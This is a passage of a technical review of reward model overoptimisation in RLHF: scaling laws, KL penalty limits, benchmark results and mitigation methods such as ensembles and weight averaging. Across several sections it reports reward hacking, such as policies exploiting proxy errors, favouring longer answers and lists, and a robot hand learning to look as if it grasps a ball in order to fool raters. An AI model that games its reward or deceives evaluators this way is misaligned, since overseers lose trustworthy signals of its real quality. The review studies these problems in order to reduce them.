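| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$ and returns to its starting level at $d=4$. Sampling 22,000 answers would give the same quality as sampling six. Best-of-$n$ would rarely lose the entire gain, because reaching $d=4$ takes an impractical 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With the same coefficients, its formula peaks at $d=e^{3}\approx20$, or about 400 nats. Real coefficients differ between the two methods, but in the experiments reinforcement learning did use far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and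 colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes $\alpha$ partly to ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy. It attributes $\beta$ mostly to failures outside the training distribution, such as a learned tendency to reward longer answers. This interpretation is plausible, but the paper fits the curves without testing what causes each term.

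Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed as the proxy grew, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. Halving $\beta$ in the example above would double the peak gold score and move the peak from 4 nats to 16. More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

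Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. But the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the current and starting policies assign to answers. A change that makes answers more accurate and one that adds a second apology receive the same penalty if they shift those probabilities equally far. The penalty also doesn't correct the reward model's mistaken scores.

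Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. They cautioned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

The KL penalty can fail even when the KL divergence stays small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme reward errors are. Suppose the starting policy gives an answer with probability one in a million, and training raises that to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If that answer scores 1,000 above average, the average reward rises by about 10, although 99% of the answers are no better than before.

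An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward with KL arbitrarily close to zero, by giving more extreme answers less often. With *light-tailed* errors, a limit on KL also limits the reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

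Existing reward models seem to be closer to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that received unusually high scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. Scores for ordinary answers also looked roughly normally distributed. These results are reassuring about extreme errors, but the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality, and real errors probably aren't. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

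The same KL divergence from the starting policy does not always do the same damage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of training that rewards varied outputs instead of penalising distance from the starting policy. In its experiments, a policy with 2.8 billion parameters collapsed at a KL where policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

One alternative is to limit each answer's probability directly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes sampling at random from the starting policy's answers that score above a threshold, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If 1% of answers pass, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely. A bad answer that starts with a probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most one in 10,000, however high its score. Under a KL penalty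 of ordinary strength, as calculated earlier, a modest lead in score could give the same answer 99% of the probability. The threshold does not correct the scores, though, so if most of the answers above it are bad, most of the outputs will be bad too.

### Larger gold models and more data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models, aiming to find the simple law for data size that Gao and colleagues had lacked. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

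They first derived a limit on how much true reward any method can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Then

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The policy can't gain more than its KL budget allows, and it can't gain from choosing among answers that no comparison covers. A larger budget therefore helps only up to about $\ln(pM)$. For best-of-$n$, the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory doesn't give an actual budget, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

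In the experiments, the peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the results for larger proxies distinguished it from $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Adding data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

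Each prompt in these experiments supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The law may therefore partly reflect the benefit of adding prompts rather than comparisons. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers that the starting policy had already written. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write answers that would almost never appear in a sample from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

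Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories, trained on pairs that Reddit users had voted on. It labelled training data for smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then wrote two stories per prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the policy trained on that choice. They measured quality by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, with the gold model deciding each match.

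When a policy of 4 billion parameters was trained with a trained reasoning judge of the same size, its gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the last common step. A policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge was rated 542 at that step. The trained judge was much more accurate on the original stories, but prolonged optimisation more than cancelled this advantage. Across eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60.

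Larger policies also peaked earlier under the reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smallest were still close to their peaks at the end. Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size, but they located peaks by KL instead of training steps, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist for grading each answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on a separate, harder set until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

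### Implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs and never queries a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, still overoptimise. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of regularisation. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

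With all three methods, win rates rose with KL and then fell. Under weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data support a rise and fall without determining the exact shape of the curve.

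The cause is the underdetermination described earlier, which here affects the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody sees the third. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so it is equally low whether each is one half or both are close to zero and the third answer has nearly all the probability. In small simulations with a single training pair, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

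*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that this is a different problem, closer to overfitting, because the policy doesn't search for answers that a reward model overrates. This affects the choice of remedy, because new labels on the policy's own answers can correct errors found through exploration, but direct training on old pairs never samples those answers. One alternative is to reweight the old pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested this on summaries judged by a gold reward model. A reweighted version of the method showed no decline under weak regularisation and stayed closer to the starting policy.

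### Where quality keeps rising

An imperfect reward model does not always cause true quality to rise and then fall as optimization continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model whose scores are all off by the same amount, which leaves every ranking unchanged.

Khalaf and colleagues prove more generally that, for best-of-$n$ and related methods, expected true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows the other three patterns. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with the proxy score, and finding the peak requires some measurements of true quality.

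Several experiments showed little or no decline. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. The frozen reward model caused severe losses in only three of the nine Atari games. Raychev and colleagues raised the best gold rating from under 400 to about 1,100 by weakening the regularisation fifty-fold, so at the usual strengths the penalty mainly limited improvement. The approximate KL recorded in that test stayed below 1 nat, so the policies may have stopped well before the peak.

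### What a gold model leaves out

In a simulation with a gold model, a single fixed network defines quality, so the proxy can err only by disagreeing with that network. Human labels add another source of error, because what people choose can differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the raters' choices would give a high score to a policy that fools them in this way, so the simulation would record success.

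The Atari experiment compared labels from people with labels from a program that judged clips by the game's score. Agents trained on human labels did better in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some people, unlike the program, tried to guide the agent by rewarding promising moves, and the agent learned to repeat those moves without making further progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not.

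A gold model can also fail under the same shift as the proxy, because it too learned from ordinary answers and training pushes the policy away from them. If the gold and proxy models come from the same family, they may share mistakes, as the reward models with a common pretraining seed did in the experiments described earlier. The policy could then raise the gold score by exploiting an error that both models make. Errors that only the gold model makes could instead lower the gold score for answers that people would still like.

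The results of the short-story experiment may depend heavily on the choice of gold model. That model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but Raychev and colleagues had no human ratings of the stories the policies wrote. The gold model rated policies trained with verdict-only judges above those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. When a different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two of those settings, it preferred the verdict-only story in 42. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the highly rated verdict-only policy began with the same line. A rater reading one pair at a time might not object to this repeated opening, which would bother someone reading the whole collection.

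## What benchmark scores say about generalisation

Few developers run gold-model experiments before choosing a reward model. Most look up its preference accuracy on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, responses from particular models, and labels produced by one procedure. Some reward models were trained on data closer to the benchmark than others, so a score of 90% can reflect broad generalisation in one model and familiar prompts in another.

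### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI published the first widely used benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), with the stated aim of testing them on out-of-distribution queries. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many pairs came from existing chatbot tests. Others contrast correct code with buggy code, or a refusal with a harmful answer.

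RewardBench's prompts were public, so they could end up in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of the Skywork preference data had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. It also lists a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* entry now classifies the benchmark as saturated, though papers as recent as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still use it.

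Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from a new set of 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked these for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Twenty language models supplied most of the responses. This variety matters because the study found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on. Most labels depend on correctness rather than taste. A program checks instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people verified every maths item. Except in a small set of questions with several right answers, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

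Scores fell by about 20 points.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct, two training datasets | 88.9 | 72.6 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, two training datasets | 85.9 | 68.0 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, one dataset, three passes at a high learning rate | 77.0 | 49.8 |

Part of the drop comes from having more responses to choose from. A model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would rank a good response above three others $0.95^3\approx86\%$ of the time if its errors were independent. Errors involving the same good response tend to coincide, so the actual penalty is smaller. The larger choice set therefore explains at most about 9 of INF-ORM's 18.5 lost points, and harder or less familiar material probably explains the rest. Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models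 than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the best recent score in *Skill-RM*. They gave a Qwen3.5-27B judge a written evaluation procedure, rubrics and checking tools, and it scored 85.0, or 86.0 with extra material for individual examples. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary scalar model, scored 84.1. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked first in Ai2's 2024 *RewardBench* launch post, scored 45.5 on the new test, according to Wang, He and colleagues (2026) in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

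The averages hide large differences between skills. The Skywork model scores 98.4 on recognising on-topic answers but 66.3 on precise instructions. These differences also depend on the training data. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu-based models on the Skywork data, the best scored 93.7 on recognising on-topic answers and 62.9 on factual accuracy. With Tulu's own preference data, the figures were 71.3 and 74.3.

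### When the prompt states the preference

RewardBench 2 has one standard of quality for everybody. *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user wants something different. Its makers worked backwards from responses to prompts:

1. A language model answers a question in four styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. A language model reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response fits best.
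3. Language models paraphrase each prompt twice, which gives 12 prompts for every four responses.

One set concerns armed robbery. Its responses include a terse legal definition, which suits someone drafting court documents, and a chatty explanation, which suits someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. All 12 prompts in the set have the same four responses, and each response is the right choice for three prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same response every time and score 25%, the same as guessing.

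Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model prompted to rank all four responses, did best of the 24 models tested, picking the right response in 49.27% of 1,097 such sets. The best scalar model, a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16%. If its errors had been independent, its 70% accuracy on single pairs would have given only 34% on sets of four. The higher score indicates that its errors tended to fall in the same sets, as the calculation for RewardBench 2 assumed.

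Of the two leaders, the Skywork model gave the same complete ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. This measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. Some of the lowest accuracies come from ties, which *RMGAP* counts as errors. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.6%, far below chance, when asked to grade each response from 1 to 10, because whole-number grades often tie.

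The prompt describes what the user needs, so missing information can't explain most of these errors. But language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, with people inspecting a 20% sample, so some errors may come from ambiguous prompts. The rest are real failures to generalise, consistent with the earlier evidence that reward models' scores depend little on the prompt.

### When the preference is hidden

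*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from a dataset that links each question to the user's earlier posts and to a list of points the user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covers those points and one that avoids them. The reward model has to prefer the first, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

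No tested model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash came closest, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. But the main test gives the reward models neither the earlier posts nor the list of points. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash both, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

They attribute the gap to an inability to infer and apply users' criteria, but a test that doesn't tell the model who the user is can't show that. Differences between users limit accuracy just as disagreement among raters does. If 70% of a bank's customers want short steps for disputing a charge and 30% want the exact terms quoted, even a reward model that generalises perfectly can't exceed 70% accuracy on that question without knowing who is asking.

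Ma and colleagues point out that accuracy above 50% is possible partly because many personal wishes match general ones. Another possible reason is that the rejected responses were somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them averages of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones.

Giving the model the user's earlier posts is a better test of generalisation. Ordinary reward models became less accurate when the researchers added ten posts to the prompt. When the researchers trained a separate model to turn the posts into a list of what the user probably wants, and supplied that list, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the result without posts. The posts evidently contain useful information that ordinary reward models fail to extract, and that part of the gap is a failure to generalise. The size of that part is unknown because nobody knows how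 accurate a model that used the posts perfectly would be.

### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that its scores must also differ enough among the answers the policy actually writes. They measure this with the *reward variance*,

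$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. With $\bar r$ as the average reward, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

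The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's logits has squared length $\sum_y\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score under the policy. This can't exceed the variance of the scores under the policy. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy, even when the scores rank those answers perfectly. For ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long.

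They also prove that, for the simple policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a single good answer a much higher score. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give another's nearly equal scores. No single leaderboard can therefore rank reward models correctly for every policy.

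The test of the theory used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model as the true reward. The learned reward models were trained on different mixtures of pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and pairs generated by the policy. All scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
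| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened but with the same ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would rank the third model above the first two, even though the third model is the least accurate on the answers it would score in training.

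After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. The flattened model, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow, helps make the accuracy correlations negative, so they don't mean that accuracy does harm.

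One pass of training also measures how quickly the true reward rises, rather than its final level. Early on, some learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as overoptimisation would predict. High variance also can't make up for poor accuracy. Of four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised the reward it assigned the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

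### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Benchmarks predict the outcome well for best-of-$n$, which uses only the ranking. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per question, with questions from seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers used a fairly weak policy to generate the answers, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice mattered less.

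They also trained policies against 17 of the reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All the policies started from the same Tulu 8B model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so its scores cannot be compared with the PPO scores.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
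|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them barely improved. Tulu and Llama 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a modest difference in lineage hurt training. Low reward variance on Tulu's answers is one possible explanation.

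The correlation between the benchmark score and the result after PPO is about 0.72 across all 17 models, but about −0.72 when the three models with reversed labels are excluded. The negative value partly reflects which models the researchers chose to include, so it isn't a general law. Among the nine well-matched models, benchmark scores span almost 19 points while results after PPO span 1.2 points, with no clear trend. The benchmark was useful for identifying broken reward models but little help in choosing among sound ones. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, so these figures exclude any later decline from overoptimisation.

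Other benchmarks have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that the RewardBench scores of top models correlated negatively with results after training. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a finding from RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios, that pairwise accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the resulting system.

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but their evidence is thin. They compared its ranking of six reward models with the ranking of the resulting outputs and got a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The benchmark did put the right model first, internlm2-7b-reward, which scores only 53.4 on RewardBench 2 in Wang and colleagues' table. The Skywork model scores 84.1 there but came fourth of the six after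 PPO. In two of the three subject areas, the policy trained against the Skywork model ended up worse than it was before PPO. This PPO run had no KL penalty, so overoptimisation is a likely cause.

### What to hold out

To estimate accuracy under shift, a developer needs test pairs that differ from the training data in a known way. A random tenth of the pairs won't do, because the same topics, response writers and raters also appear in the other nine tenths. It is better to set aside whole sources:

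- For prompt shift, hold out a complete topic. The bank could train without any questions about loans and test on them. All pairs from one prompt should stay on the same side of the split.
- For response shift, hold out everything written by one language model, preferably one from a different family.
- For preference shift, hold out one group of raters, and have them label some of the same pairs as the others.
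- For policy-induced shift, collect labels on answers from the policy that the reward model will train, including those with the highest scores out of many samples.

Each test should change only one factor where possible, and it should be large enough to detect the differences that matter. When accuracy is near 75%, distinguishing a 5-point difference between two test sets from chance requires about 600 pairs in each.

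If the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, most of the labelling budget should go to the policy's own answers. The developer can also compute reward variance from these answers without labels. To preview the effect of training cheaply, the developer can draw 64 answers to each prompt and ask people to compare the top-scoring one with one drawn at random. If people prefer the top-scoring answer only about half the time, the reward model is selecting for something other than quality even before training changes the policy.

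## Training methods that improve generalisation without new labels

When a reward model fails on a new topic or on an unfamiliar chatbot's answers, its developer can pay for new human labels, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Several methods are meant to get more from existing labels by changing the training loss, combining several reward models, or adding unlabelled text from the new source. They typically raise accuracy on unfamiliar data by a few points, but sometimes lower it by a few.

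### Preserving pretrained features

A reward model's output layer starts with random weights. The gradients that correct this layer also change the pretrained layers below it, and can damage features that the training pairs don't need but new data might. ANCHOR, described earlier, penalises movement away from a frozen copy of the model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, had already tried a method that needs no second copy. They keep the original output layer, which predicts words, next to the new one that gives the score. Both layers use the same internal vectors, and training minimises

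$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\big).$$

The second term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred response, so the vectors have to remain useful for generating text.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of public preference data. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that collection and on two datasets outside it. Each cell below gives two accuracies, the first after training on 400,000 pairs and the second after training on 40,000.

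| Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Pretrained layers frozen | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Ensemble of three models | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| With the text loss | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

On both unfamiliar datasets, training with the text loss on a tenth of the data beat training with the ordinary loss on all of it. Freezing the pretrained layers gave the worst results, so the features need to change somewhat.

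Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that the text loss raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. Wu and Choudhury found that the method reduced performance slightly on translated pairs and sharply, from 84% to 75%, when only ten labelled examples were available. It did help with their hardest transfer, from fragments of argument to whole essays, raising the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.51 to 0.56.

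HAF-RM, the hybrid method of Liu, Shen and colleagues, adds the direct preference optimisation loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

It therefore also trains the word-predicting layer to make rejected responses less likely relative to preferred ones. Yang and colleagues tested almost the same combination. With 400,000 pairs, the combination scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, nearly as well as the text loss, but with 40,000 pairs it scored only 71.6%.

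Liu, Shen and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on related ones. Averaged over the datasets, HAF-RM beat the ordinary loss by 0.9 to 2.3 points, depending on the base model. On RewardBench, they report average gains of 8.4, 6.8 and 7.8 points for the three base models. However, the 8.4 is the sum of five gains that average 1.7, and the other two averages depend heavily on a few very large gains, including one of 33 points. HAF-RM did worse than the ordinary loss in nine of the 30 comparisons.

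Other changes to the loss target specific weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes overconfidence to large differences in the length of the model's internal vectors. The score is the product of an internal vector and the output weights, so doubling the vector's length doubles the score. Policies trained with the paper's more robust reward models wrote 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) addresses the problem of reward models giving too little weight to the prompt by separating the part of the reward that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't.

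Richer labels may help more than any of these changes. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a model that also learned from ratings on several criteria scored 83.2% on HHH-Alignment under Yang and colleagues' protocol, compared with 79.6% for the next best method.

### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

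$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_k r_k,\qquad \min_k r_k,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k(r_k).$$

Suppose three reward models score two possible replies from a bank chatbot. A request for the customer's PIN scores 3, 0 and 0, and a sound answer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The request has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.9. The sound answer has the higher minimum, 0.8 against 0. It also ranks higher under the third rule, the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with about 0.9 against 0 when $\lambda=0.5$. If all three models score the request at 3, every rule selects the request.

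How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how far its members' errors overlap. If each member's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five ensemble members and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the variance falls by 48%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 16%, and adding more members could never reduce it by more than 20%.

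Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model tend to have highly correlated errors. They start with the same features and learn from the same labels, and differ only in details such as the order of the data and the random initial weights of the new layer. When the labels fit more than one rule, as in the earlier example with quality and length, the shared features largely determine which rule each model learns.

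Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. They used the largest of these models to pick the best of several summaries, and a still larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, to judge the picks against the original policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores eventually fell for many single models and some ensembles with shared pretraining, but rarely for ensembles with separate pretraining. Evaluation with a language model that was not trained on the preference data showed more overoptimisation, so the judge probably shared some of the reward models' errors. Cautious ways of combining the ensemble's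 scores had little advantage over taking the mean.

Pretraining each member of an ensemble separately doesn't remove errors that come from the labels. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in a list format. After reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long as before, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The individual reward models shared these tendencies, so combining their scores didn't cancel them out.

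Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less. One uses a single network with several output layers, and another gives each member its own small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. The adapters reduced overoptimisation more. This fits the argument about shared features, because members that differ only in their output layers share the rest of the network.

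WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_k\theta_k .$$

The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. When the originals' weights are close together, its score is approximately the mean of their scores, so it has the benefits of a mean ensemble but doesn't provide a measure of disagreement. The originals all start from the same pretrained model, because networks from separate pretraining runs generally can't be averaged this way. WARM therefore can't use the diversity from separate pretraining runs, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

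### Using unlabelled answers from the new distribution

A developer can easily sample thousands of answers from the current policy, even when nobody has time to label them. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these unlabelled answers in a method called MetaRM.

Dou and colleagues began by sampling two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, before and after reinforcement learning, and measuring the difference in reward between the two. After training, most of the differences were close to zero. They conclude that the reward model had lost its ability to tell answers apart. But they found that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers much less varied, which could also explain the result, since two nearly identical answers should get nearly identical scores.

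MetaRM tries to widen the differences again. Each update uses a batch of the original labelled pairs and a batch of prompts with $k$ unlabelled answers each, where $k$ was 5 in the experiments:

1. Measure how far apart the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of the unlabelled answers are:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i-r_j|\big).$$

2. Take a temporary step that increases this measure, $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
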